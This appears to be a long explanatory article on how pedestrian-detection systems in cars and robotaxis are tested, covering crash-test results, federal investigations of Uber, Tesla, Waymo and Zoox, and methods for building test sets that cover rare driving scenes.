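Night performance has improved considerably since 2019. On average, workwear helped slightly, but the Accord never braked when the dummy wore it. With the dummy in ordinary clothes, the Accord braked in three of five runs and avoided it in two. With so few runs, this difference could be due to chance. If workwear made no difference, there would be an 8% chance that all three braking runs were with ordinary clothes. The CR-V, also a Honda, failed to respond to reflective clothing, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

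AAA's counts of avoided collisions also depend on more than perception. In the 2025 tests, the driver lifted off the accelerator after a warning, which noticeably slows an electric car. By day, the Model 3 avoided the ordinary dummy in three of five runs without automatic braking.

### Tuning to a published test

Car makers know the scenarios in advance because IIHS publishes documents such as its *P-AEB Test Protocol* (2019) online. They can adjust a system until it does well with the test dummy at the test speeds, much as developers can tune a network to its test set.

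Publishing the test also has benefits. When IIHS made a good pedestrian rating a condition for its safety awards, one in five of the vehicles it tested had a superior rating. Two years later, nearly half of the systems did. Cars with pedestrian braking have lower crash rates in daylight than cars without it, which is evidence that the system works for real people as well as for dummies. This comparison can't show how much the ratings contributed.

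Kidd and Spivey warn that standard dummies may encourage makers to design their software too narrowly. Their results fit that explanation, but also a simpler one, that the training images contained few people with reflective strips. Ordinary clothes that differ from the dummy's usual outfit would be a better test for narrow design, because training images must contain plenty of them. The white outfit is close to such a test, and its results are mixed. Under street lighting, the CR-V braked much harder for white than for black, while the CX-5 did clearly worse with white, but only at 20 lux.

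Kidd and Spivey recommend that testing organisations vary the dummy's clothing, and AAA wants official tests to include high-visibility clothing. Testers could also publish a range of clothes and speeds and choose from it at random on test day, so carmakers would have to prepare for the whole range.

### The US braking rule

In May 2024 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, issued Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 127 (FMVSS 127). It requires new cars and light trucks to detect pedestrians in both daylight and darkness and to brake for them automatically at speeds up to 45 mph (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026, *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*). NHTSA estimated that the whole standard, which also covers collisions with other vehicles, would save at least 360 lives a year. An industry group challenged the standard in court in January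 2025, and the case has been on hold since the following month.

The dispute is mainly about how well the systems must work. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) reports that twenty manufacturers have already met a voluntary commitment to fit emergency braking to nearly all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds.

On November 24, 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the automatic emergency braking deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light. The 2029 deadline stands unless NHTSA adopts the change after a 60-day comment period. The campaign group Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety calls the proposal "an unnecessary delay"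 (Perez, 2026, *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars*).

The Camry's five stops in AAA's night test show that an ordinary production car can avoid a pedestrian in the dark at 25 mph. They are weak evidence that one could do so at 45 mph, where the braking distance is more than three times as long and low beams may not reach far enough.

NHTSA is also asking for data on unnecessary braking. Every run in the IIHS and AAA trials had a dummy in the car's path, so those trials would not detect an increase in unnecessary braking if a manufacturer lowered a system's confidence threshold.

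## Federal investigations of vehicles on the road

Police reports on pedestrian crashes rarely show whether the camera, the software or the brakes failed. Federal investigators can often find out, because they can demand the vehicle's logs and video and the company's design documents. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates individual accidents and recommends changes, while NHTSA investigates defects and can order recalls.

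The NTSB's best-known case of this kind concerns the first pedestrian killed by an automated test car. On the night of March 18, 2018, a vehicle that Uber was developing for driverless taxis killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the sensors first detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. The car was travelling at about 44 mph, so it was then more than 100 metres away, and an emergency stop would have taken about 35 metres.

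The software classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was moving steadily into the car's path. Uber's engineers had also not accounted for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. When the software did predict a collision, 1.2 seconds before the impact, a one-second delay meant to prevent false alarms postponed its response. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the safety operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures as a contributing factor.

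Ordinary detection metrics would have described this failure poorly. CODA's matching rule ignores classes, so it would have counted her as detected. The nuScenes rule would have counted misses where the system misclassified her, but it would have counted the same misses for a system that kept her earlier positions and braked in time.

### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) steers, accelerates and brakes, but a driver has to supervise it. In mid-2021 Tesla began dropping radar from its cars and relying on cameras alone. Sun glare, fog or dust can make camera images useless, so Tesla added a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver.

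NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. By March 18, 2026, it had identified nine, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). It then upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the stage before it can seek a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to the Chinese news report *特斯拉就首例FSD行人致命事故达成和解，NHTSA调查持续深入* (IT之家, 2026).

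The fatal crash happened on an Arizona highway in November 2023. Glare had contributed to an earlier collision there, and a 71-year-old woman had left her car to help direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y using FSD then hit her at high speed. Her family settled with Tesla in June 2026. A random sample of road images would hardly ever include a pedestrian standing on a highway in low sun, although pedestrians, highways and low sun are each fairly common.

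Tesla's responses led NHTSA to identify more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD lost track of a vehicle in its path or never detected it. The degradation software also failed, either by not recognising the poor visibility or by warning the driver too late. In ISO 21448 terms, glare was the triggering condition and the missing vehicle was the wrong output. The driver could still have prevented the crash, but only with a timely warning.

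NHTSA alleges that the defect is the missing or late warning, not the failure to detect the vehicle. This framing is sensible for a supervised system, since any camera will sometimes face the sun. It also means that Tesla needs test results for both the software that detects vehicles and the software that recognises when that detection has become unreliable.

Tesla began developing an update to the degradation software on June 28, 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine known crashes if the cars had had it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented those three, and it does not cover the other six. Tesla has also announced a change in how its software processes camera signals, which it says eliminates the loss of performance in glare. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla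 had released that change or which cars had it.

The nine crashes are probably an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labels prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting for part of the period.

### A demand for results by slice

On July 2, 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). In the eighth, NHTSA asks for the greatest distance at which the system can detect an object, the distance at which it can classify one, and how accurately it measures relative speed. Tesla has to answer separately for clear and well-lit conditions, fog, smoke, and glare. Where fog or smoke varies in thickness, Tesla also has to state the density or visibility range that each figure applies to.

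These are results by slice, and an invented example shows why NHTSA would want them. Suppose a system detects a stopped car at 150 metres in clear air but at only 60 metres when it faces a low sun, as it does for 1% of its driving. Its average detection distance is 149 metres. At 65 mph, an emergency stop takes about 72 metres if the system reacts within 0.4 seconds and about 104 metres if a driver needs 1.5 seconds to take over. The average detection distance is long enough for either stop, but 60 metres is too short for both, so a driver in glare who waits for the system to detect the stopped car will hit it.

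NHTSA also wants the sizes of the training, validation and test sets behind two versions of the degradation software, and the number of examples in each set that show fog, glare or airborne dust. It asks for the classification threshold and the counts of true and false positives and negatives. True negatives are meaningful for this software because every moment of clear visibility without a warning is one, although they have no use in scoring an object detector.

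Together, these answers could settle whether Tesla had a coverage gap. If the test set contained very few glare scenes, a good overall score was no evidence that the software could handle glare. If it contained many and the software failed on them, the tests had exposed the weakness, and investigators would need to ask why Tesla released the software. If the software did well on many glare scenes, that would suggest those scenes differed from the ones in the crashes.

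NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes increased the number of missed objects. It separately asks about a 2024 update that turned a visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. If drivers overlooked the yellow alert, even a perfect detector of poor visibility would have prevented fewer crashes.

In the twelfth question, NHTSA quotes 15 statements from Tesla's website and from posts by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one post, Tesla wrote that its fleet drives half a million miles every 3.5 minutes and that FSD can therefore "react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter, no matter how rare". That is about 75 billion miles a year. In Koopman's heavy-tailed example, each kind of surprise occurs once per 100 billion miles, so the fleet would miss almost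 half of the kinds in any one year. Encountering a surprise also improves the network only if somebody notices it, labels it and retrains the network. Tesla has difficulty identifying its own crashes, which is a reason to doubt that it notices every rare scene that ends without a crash.

Tesla had until August 12, 2026, to answer, and it could ask NHTSA to keep parts of the answers confidential. It has said publicly that it updated its cameras and improved its software to deal with the problem. If the detection distances for fog and glare stay confidential, outsiders won't be able to check that claim.

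### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo runs driverless taxis. US traffic law generally requires drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. On September 22, 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for such a bus and then drove around it, close to children who were getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites a media report of the incident. Because Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, NHTSA considered it likely that there had been similar incidents.

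*School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), an email from the head of NHTSA's defects office to Waymo, cites a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, that documents 19 cases of Waymo cars passing school buses. NPR (2025) reported that in one case the car passed the bus "while the student was still in the road". Schools in Atlanta recorded six violations.

It would be natural to assume that the cars did not recognise the buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which the company had to file with NHTSA, gives a different explanation:

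1. Waymo's software has features that keep its cars from blocking public buses, school buses and other priority vehicles.
2. A software release of August 20, 2025, changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way of that bus or of another priority vehicle.
4. The car then drove on to clear the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

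The cars had slowed or stopped, so the perception system had worked and the error was in prediction and planning. A perfect score on a test set of school-bus images would not have prevented it. Companies usually change a prediction method because the new one is better on average. If that was true here, the release improved typical behaviour but created a failure in a rare scenario.

Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October 2025, and the company updated all affected cars between November 5 and 17. It filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles on December 10. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for the behaviour and no collisions. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company said its cars were now better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses. The Austin district disagreed that the problem was over and told NHTSA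 of five incidents in November after Waymo said it had updated the software. It also asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times. Some of the five incidents may have involved cars still waiting for the update, because the rollout took almost two weeks.

The district also helped Waymo record its school buses with their lights and stop arms in use. The recordings can improve a perception system, particularly if the district's buses have unusual lights, but they cannot correct a rule that makes a car give way to the bus by driving past it. They also show a few buses in a few positions, so they provide few independent examples.

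### The wrong answer from Michigan

On January 12, 2026, eight weeks after the update, a Waymo car passed another stopped school bus in Austin, this time after first stopping for it. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the morning was clear and the street had two lanes in each direction and a turning lane. The Waymo car, which had no passengers and was coming from the opposite direction, was the first vehicle to stop for the bus.

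Three human drivers then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistance worker in Novi, Michigan, about whether this was a school bus with active signals. A fourth human driver went past. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the Waymo car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still extended. A human driver behind it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, five of them with human drivers, and nobody was hurt.

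The car was correct to stop for the school bus at first, and a person made the decisive mistake. But the software was evidently not certain enough about the signals to keep waiting without help, even in daylight on a dry road. That may have been a limit of perception, or Waymo may have programmed its cars to ask for help whenever they stop for a school bus. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

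Remote assistance adds the workers' miss rate to the software's. Suppose cars ask for help in 5% of encounters with stopped school buses and the workers give a wrong "No" 1% of the time. Even if the software makes no mistakes by itself, one encounter in 2,000 would end in a violation, or one or two a week at 3,000 encounters a week. A test set for the perception system cannot measure the workers' errors, so Waymo would have to test the software and the workers together.

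### Incidents after the fix

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether an earlier recall worked. It covers 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal.

This is evidence that the update did not solve the whole problem, but not that it had no effect. The faulty behaviour lasted about nine weeks before the update was complete, while the following year had roughly 35 school weeks. If, for example, there had been nine incidents before and 15 after, most would have followed the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen from one to about 0.4 while Waymo's fleet grew. Outsiders can't do this calculation with real figures because NHTSA's filing marks the total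 as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

The later incidents may also have had other causes. The January case involved a remote worker's wrong answer, a factor that is not part of the recall report's explanation. NHTSA intends to find out what caused the incidents after the fix and whether the fix was adequate.

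Waymo replied that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time, and violations may have gone uncited.

### Fewer injuries overall, more danger at the bus

Waymo defends its record with figures for the whole fleet. In December 2025 its chief safety officer told The Robot Report that Waymo has twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. By 2026 the company was claiming a 95% reduction in serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026) in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

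The company's figures and the school districts' complaints can both be right. One reason is that they count different things. A car that illegally passes a bus without touching anyone adds nothing to the number of injury crashes, however close the child was. The other reason is that a fleet-wide crash rate is a frequency-weighted average, just like an overall miss rate. Here is an invented example in which human drivers and robotaxis cover the same number of miles in a year:

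| Pedestrian injury crashes per year | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| At stopped school buses | 0.1 | 1 |
| Everywhere else | 119.9 | 9 |
| Total | 120 | 10 |

The robotaxis have one-twelfth as many pedestrian injury crashes overall as the other fleet, but ten times as many at school buses. The total is the right basis for a city choosing between the two fleets, because 110 fewer people get hurt with the robotaxis. It is not suitable for deciding whether the robotaxis should be allowed to drive past schools at 7:30 a.m. or whether their school-bus software needs another repair.

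Comparing robotaxis with human drivers at school buses requires the number of violations per encounter for both. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January 2026 that its cars safely navigate thousands of school-bus encounters a week, Education Week (2026) reported. But that number may include buses that were driving along, and only buses with active signals matter. If Waymo had 30,000 encounters in ten weeks and 25 violations, the rate would be one in 1,200. If only a tenth of those buses had their signals on, it would be one in 120. The five human drivers in Austin show that people break this law too, perhaps often, but a single stop is too little to estimate a rate from.

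Counting injuries instead would take far too long. If a fleet goes a school year without striking a child at a stopped bus, its expected rate could still be as high as three such crashes a year, by the rule of three. Violations are more frequent, so they are easier to measure, and that is a good reason to take them seriously before anyone gets hurt.

Fleet-wide figures also leave out how a crash happened. In January 2026 a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Waymo emphasised that the car had slowed greatly before the impact. NHTSA is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a school area at drop-off time. Even if a perception system detects a child at the first possible moment, the car can still hit the child if its planning software has chosen a speed that is safe only when no child appears.

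### Water, closed lanes and smoke

Five other recalls in 2026 involved scenes that are rare but clearly part of city or freeway driving. In the first, on April 20, an empty Waymo car reached a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the defect as slowing without stopping, so most of the fault was in planning. Perception may have contributed, since cameras and lidar detect the surface of water much more easily than its depth.

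Waymo shrank the operational design domain (ODD) as an interim remedy by restricting driving at times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This is a legitimate fix, but the company must predict floods well enough to keep its cars away from them.

Closed freeway lanes exposed errors in both perception and planning. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix six times in April without recognising them. On May 18, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction. Waymo attributed those events to the cars giving priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, not recognising the construction zone, or both. The first cause is a planning error and the second a perception error, but the report does not give the number of cars affected by each.

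Waymo suspended freeway driving, updated the software in June to correct both faults, and resumed on June 25. Rivers reports eight more closed-lane incidents between October 1 and November 6 and three on November 9. None caused a collision or an injury. California then banned Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, and the company stopped freeway trips nationwide. In November, Waymo issued a second recall for the problem, covering all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. On the same day, it also recalled them for failing to stay stopped when police officers signalled by hand.

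The eleven incidents after the June update could mean that it fixed only the arrangements of cones and signs that Waymo had already encountered. That would fit a heavy tail, in which nearly every roadworks site differs a little from the last. But the number of closures the cars handled correctly is unknown, as is the number of freeway miles they drove before and after the update. A lower failure rate over far more driving could also have produced eleven incidents.

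The smoke case is the clearest failure of perception among these recalls. On June 20, 2026, an empty car from Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, encountered heavy smoke that hid a fire scene with no cones around it. The car entered the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote worker guided it out in reverse. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026) describes the defect as software that may not detect and respond to heavy smoke. Zoox updated all 105 cars by July 15 and said it knew of no similar events. One event in such a small fleet is consistent with a wide range of true event rates.

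A week before that recall, the top US auto safety official complained of a "clear pattern" of driverless vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers, according to Reuters' *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026). A large fleet in a big city routinely encounters emergencies, and a car in the wrong place can delay a fire engine without being in a crash.

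Sorting the cases by where the error arose gives a mixed picture:

| Case | Perception | Prediction and planning | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Found the woman but kept changing her class | Lost her path and delayed braking | Operator was looking at a phone |
| Tesla, poor visibility | Lost or never detected vehicles ahead | No separate fault known | Drivers got a late warning or none |
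| Waymo, school buses, autumn 2025 | Worked well enough for the cars to slow or stop | Cars drove on to clear the way | No known role |
| Waymo, Austin, January 2026 | Possibly unsure about the signals | Car stopped, then followed the answer | Remote worker gave a wrong answer |
| Waymo, flood | Detected the water | Slowed but did not stop | No known role |
| Waymo, closed freeway lanes | Missed some closures | Gave other hazards priority | No known role |
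| Zoox, smoke | Did not detect heavy smoke | Braked hard inside the scene | Remote worker guided the car out |

A better perception test set might have exposed the weaknesses in the Tesla and Zoox cases and in some of the freeway cases. It would not have helped with the 2025 school-bus defect and probably would have helped little with the flood.

### What reaches the public record

The cases in the table reached investigators in very different ways, so the table is not a reliable count of how often each part fails. Companies have to report certain crashes to NHTSA, but the Atlanta case came from a news video. The school bus in the January 12 Austin case had several outside cameras, including some that film vehicles passing its stop arm. A robotaxi that makes an equally dangerous mistake at an ordinary crosswalk may leave no record outside the company. The difference between Austin's 19 cases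 and Atlanta's six could be due to better cameras or more robotaxi traffic in Austin as easily as to worse driving there.

Exposure data are also missing. NHTSA asked Tesla for monthly mileage in each driving mode, which would give a crash rate for FSD as a whole, but that request did not include a breakdown by visibility. Without the number of miles driven in fog or glare, nobody can calculate a crash rate for those conditions. Waymo's total of two million miles a week similarly does not show how often its vehicles encounter school buses, flooded roads or closed lanes.

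Companies also withhold details of individual crashes. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two people died in separate crashes involving Teslas that were standing still in live traffic lanes with driver assistance engaged, and that Tesla redacted the reasons from its reports. A phantom object, a planning error or a sensor fault could make a car stop like that. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal filings and raised the same problem of redacted records. Driver assistance was engaged in each, but this does not establish that it caused any of them.

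The most serious gap in the evidence on test sets is that the companies' own test sets are not public. When a Zoox car fails to detect smoke, the tests may have contained little smoke, they may have contained plenty but used a metric that averaged the failures away, or the engineers may have known of the weakness and judged it too rare to delay the release. The car's behavior on the road would not show which explanation is right. NHTSA's request for the number of fog, glare and dust examples in Tesla's data is one of the few attempts to find out directly.

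## How test sets that cover rare scenarios are built, and what they still miss

A random sample of city driving will almost never include a fire scene hidden in smoke, like the one the Zoox car entered. To get such scenes into a test set, developers can work out beforehand which ones could be dangerous, search old recordings for them, or create them on a test track or in a simulator.

### Planning from hazards

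Chemical engineers look for dangers with a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). They go through a plant part by part and combine each property of a part with guide words such as "more", "less" and "none". "Flow" and "none", for instance, make them ask what happens if a pipe is blocked. In 2015 Zendel and colleagues adapted the procedure to computer vision and called it CV-HAZOP. For a pedestrian detector, it works roughly like this:

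1. List everything that affects the picture, such as the light sources, the air, the objects and the camera.
2. List the properties of each, such as the brightness of a light source.
3. Combine every property with every guide word and write down what could go wrong.
4. Check whether the test set contains pictures of each hazard, and collect the missing ones.

In an example from Sahu and Carlan, combining the intensity of a light source with the guide word "more" suggests overexposed objects. The procedure could also have predicted two of the failures on roads and test tracks. Combining "reflectivity of clothing" with "more" suggests the reflective strips for which two SUVs did not brake, and combining "number of cones" with "none" suggests the unmarked fire scene. But such hazards are easy to find in hindsight. Thirty properties and ten guide words give 300 combinations, and a team has to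 judge which of them to include pictures of.

Moustafa, Bieshaar and colleagues, in *A Concept for Requirements-Driven Identification and Mitigation of Dataset Gaps*, start from the requirements for the detector. They describe the operational design domain (ODD) as a list of variables with permitted values, such as time of day, weather and distance to the pedestrian. They then compare how often each combination occurs in the data with how often it should occur in the ODD. A dataset can fall short in several ways:

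- It has hardly any pictures taken at night.
- It has plenty of night pictures, but none with a wheelchair user.
- It has wheelchair users at night, but they are all the same person on the same street.

Counting night pictures would not reveal that the wheelchair users are missing or all alike.

For every condition o in the ODD, Moustafa and colleagues require

P(s ≥ τ | o) ≥ 1 − α

where s is the detector's performance, τ the target and α the accepted chance of being wrong. A detector can fail this check because it performs badly or because the developers have too few examples to know. Suppose the target is a miss rate of at most 5%, with 95% confidence. If the detector finds all ten wheelchair users in the test set, its true miss rate could still be as high as 26%, so the developers need more examples (59 without a miss would be enough). If it misses 30 out of 100, they need a better detector.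 Moustafa and colleagues present this as a concept and report no experiments, so it remains to be seen how many real gaps the method finds.

### Covering combinations

Suppose an ODD has six factors (light, weather, road type, type of pedestrian, clothing, and what partly hides the pedestrian) with four values each. That makes 4⁶ = 4,096 combinations. Pairwise testing only requires every two values of different factors to appear together in at least one scene. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair of factors has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, so there are 240 value pairs to cover.

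Each scene has a value for all six factors, so it covers 15 value pairs. Covering every pair takes at least 16 scenes, because each scene can include only one of the 16 combinations of light and weather. A well-chosen set of about 20 scenes covers all 240 pairs, while 20 scenes with random values would leave about 66 uncovered on average.

With three factors of two values each, four scenes are enough:

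| Scene | Light | Weather | Pedestrian |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Day | Dry | On foot |
| 2 | Day | Rain | Wheelchair user |
| 3 | Night | Dry | Wheelchair user |
| 4 | Night | Rain | On foot |

Every pair of values appears somewhere in this table, but no scene has a wheelchair user at night in the rain. If the detector fails only when all three occur together, it will pass every test. The larger example has 1,280 possible triples of values. Twenty scenes can cover at most 400 of them, and covering them all takes at least 64 scenes. Moustafa and colleagues suggest testing larger combinations only where they are critical for safety. This keeps the number of tests manageable, but someone must know which combinations those are.

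Pairwise coverage also does not account for the number of examples. Sahu and Carlan point out that a single picture can satisfy the criterion, and a detector that passes one test could still have a miss rate of up to 95%.

A more basic weakness is that the method covers only factors that somebody has listed. Sahu and Carlan tested a network that marks railway tracks in pictures taken from trains and trams. Their test data covered 712 of 714 pairs of labels, or 99.7%. The only weather labels were sunny, rainy and cloudy, so the coverage figure did not show that fog was untested. When they added artificial fog to the test pictures, the network's overlap score (mean IoU) fell from 57.7% to 43.9%. Real fog might lower it more or less.

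### Searching recorded drives

Companies with large fleets already have recordings of many rare scenes, but they need a definition of "rare" that a program can apply to millions of clips. Three datasets from 2026 use quite different definitions, and each misses different rare scenes.

In *nuReasoning*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) cut driving logs from the robotaxi company Motional into 30-second clips and had the vision-language model Gemini 3.1 Pro rate each clip's difficulty from 1 to 10, using the front camera. Human experts reviewed the clips rated 5 or higher and confirmed 82% of them. This figure measures the model's precision, but its recall is unknown because the experts did not review any rare scenes it rated below 5.

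A clip also had to show the car changing its behaviour, for example by braking or changing lanes, because of something unusual. This rule removes unusual events that don't affect driving. But it also removes clips that a perception test needs, such as those where the car fails to detect a pedestrian and drives on as before, unless a safety driver steps in.

Wagner, Taş and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning models do not yet follow their reasoning in autonomous driving*, sort by type of scene. Their dataset, KITScenes LongTail, comes from two years of recording in south-west Germany and includes roadworks, accidents, road closures and bad weather. They chose further types by comparison with nuScenes, treating anything outside its most common 80% as rare. Night driving qualifies because about 88% of nuScenes scenes are from the daytime, though it isn't rare on real roads. The definition is useful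 for filling gaps in nuScenes, but it doesn't measure how rare something is in traffic.

For Fidelity Driving Bench, Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Blind Spot of Adaptation*, count words. They merged 15 driving datasets with written descriptions and had a language model extract the elements of each scene, such as "police officer" or "geese". An element e then gets the rarity score

r(e) = log((N + α)/(nₑ + α))

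where N is the number of images, nₑ the number that contain the element, and α a small constant that prevents division by zero. Among 200,000 images, an element that occurs in 20 has a score of about 9.2, and one that occurs in 180,000 has a score of about 0.1. An image's score is the sum over its elements, adjusted so that long lists of common objects do not push it up. Reviewers narrowed the top 1.25%, about 2,500 images, down to 1,000.

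A sum of separate scores ignores unusual combinations. A person lying on the road gets a low score if the description lists only "person" and "road". An object that the description leaves out adds nothing to the score, however rare it is.

| Dataset | Size | Part for testing | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| nuReasoning | 20,000 clips of 20 seconds | 1,000 clips, kept private | Adding explanations of scenes to the training data raised a driving model's planning score from 65.0 to 73.1 out of 100 |
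| KITScenes LongTail | 1,000 scenarios of 9 seconds | 400 scenarios | In 50% to 97% of scenarios, depending on the model, the planned path did not match everything the model had said it would do |
| Fidelity Driving Bench | 180,000 training scenes | 1,000 images | Models lost some of their ability to notice rare objects when developers trained them further on driving data |

Only the last result is directly about perception. The general-purpose model InternVL3-8B scored 55 out of 100 for mentioning the noteworthy objects in a picture. RecogDrive-8B, a driving model built from it, scored 41, although it answered questions about traffic slightly better (45.5 against 42.4). Average performance on driving tasks is therefore a poor guide to whether a model still notices noteworthy objects. However, the score can understate what a model recognises, because a language model checks only whether the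 written answer mentions each object.

### Rare scenes and hard scenes

In nuReasoning, a rating of 10 stands for scenes that are "highly challenging or rare", which combines difficulty and rarity in one score. Xia, Bao and colleagues (2026) measured the two separately in *Exposing the Long-tail in Embodied Urban Navigation via Scalable Learning*. They collected about 500 hours of video filmed by people walking through 30 cities and trained a model to plan a path for a delivery robot or similar machine. They then examined 287,820 short episodes they had set aside.

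An episode counted as rare if it combined objects, positions and movements that seldom occur together in the videos. It counted as hard if the model's planned path was among the worst 3%, either on average or at its end point. Of the hard episodes, 24% were rare, and of the rare episodes, 14% were hard. For every 100,000 episodes, this works out as follows:

| | Hard | Not hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 1,190 | 7,030 |
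| Not rare | 3,730 | 88,050 |

A rare episode was more than three times as likely to be hard as a common one, so rarity helps identify hard episodes. But a test set of only rare episodes would leave out three quarters of the hard ones, and most of the episodes in it would not be unusually hard for the model. The exact numbers should be treated with some caution, because Xia and colleagues say they counted the top 5% as rare, but their two percentages imply about 8%.

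"Hard" is also relative, since even an excellent model has a worst 3% of episodes. In a separate test set, the average error was 29 centimetres for hard episodes and 9 centimetres overall. An extra 20 centimetres may be harmless on an empty pavement. The study measured planned paths, so the overlap could be different for missed pedestrians.

A set of rare scenes measures how well a system copes with conditions it seldom meets. Developers can choose the scenes without looking at any model's errors, so they can use the same set for several models and reweight the results if they know how often each condition occurs. A set of hard scenes shows where a particular model fails. It is more useful for fixing that model, but its miss rate is high by design, and it is unfair for comparing models. If developers collect 100 pedestrians that detector A missed, detector B might find 70 of them and look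 far better, even if it is equally good overall and simply makes different errors. When Li and colleagues assembled CODA, they removed common objects that a detector recognised, so part of that set also depends on one detector's errors.

Hard scenes also go out of date when the model changes. Xia and colleagues trained their model further on hard episodes alone. Its average error on a fixed set of hard episodes fell from 29 to 23 centimetres, but its error on all episodes rose from 9 to 12. Mixing in random episodes lowered the error on hard ones to 22 centimetres without raising the overall error. A team that tested only on the old hard set would have judged training on hard episodes alone to be an improvement and missed the increase in overall error.

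### Staged and simulated scenes

Some scenes are too dangerous to wait for, so teams stage them. Test tracks use dummies, and in Austin the school district staged its buses with lights and stop arms so that Waymo could record them. Staged scenes are recorded with real sensors in real light, but a team can build only a limited number of them.

A simulator can produce thousands of test scenarios. In *Adaptive scenario selection for simulative testing of perception functions in automated driving*, Bernhard (2024) connected a pedestrian detector to a simple braking system in the CARLA simulator. He built eight encounters between a car and a pedestrian, based on the test scenarios of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety programme. In each, he could vary the pedestrian's position, speed, appearance and movement, and the sun, fog and rain. These settings gave 8,102 pairs of values to cover.

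Bernhard compared random and pairwise testing with adaptive methods, giving each 1,000 runs per encounter. An adaptive method learns from earlier runs which settings bring the car close to a collision, and picks the next settings accordingly. He concludes that adaptive testing finds failures efficiently and that training on those failures makes the detector more robust.

What counts as a failure depends on his score, the adjusted time-to-collision:

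adjusted TTC = lowest TTC during the run / (1 + number of false positives)

The formula combines two kinds of error, misses and phantoms, in one score. If the car's minimum time to collision is one second and a phantom pedestrian appears in ten frames, the score is 1/11, or about 0.09. That is below Bernhard's threshold of 0.1, so a run with a safe stop gets the score of a near-collision. Developers who use such a search should look at misses and phantoms separately.

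Search methods also cannot find failures on anything missing from the simulator's library. Bernhard's pedestrians, for example, can walk, text, crouch, limp, stumble or move as if drunk, but none uses a wheelchair.

Bernhard trained and tested his detector only on simulated images and did not address how these differ from real ones. Before simulated results can support a claim about real roads, developers need evidence that the detector fails in the same situations in both. They could rebuild 100 real scenes in the simulator and run the detector on both versions. Suppose it misses the pedestrian in 20 real scenes and 20 simulated ones. If only four scenes are on both lists, the overlap is no larger than chance would produce (20% of 20), and a failure in the simulator does not predict one on the road, even though the miss rates match. A checkerboard test, which Bernhard shows for the simulated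 camera, can confirm that the geometry is right, but not that a neural network responds to simulated wet asphalt or skin as it does to the real thing.

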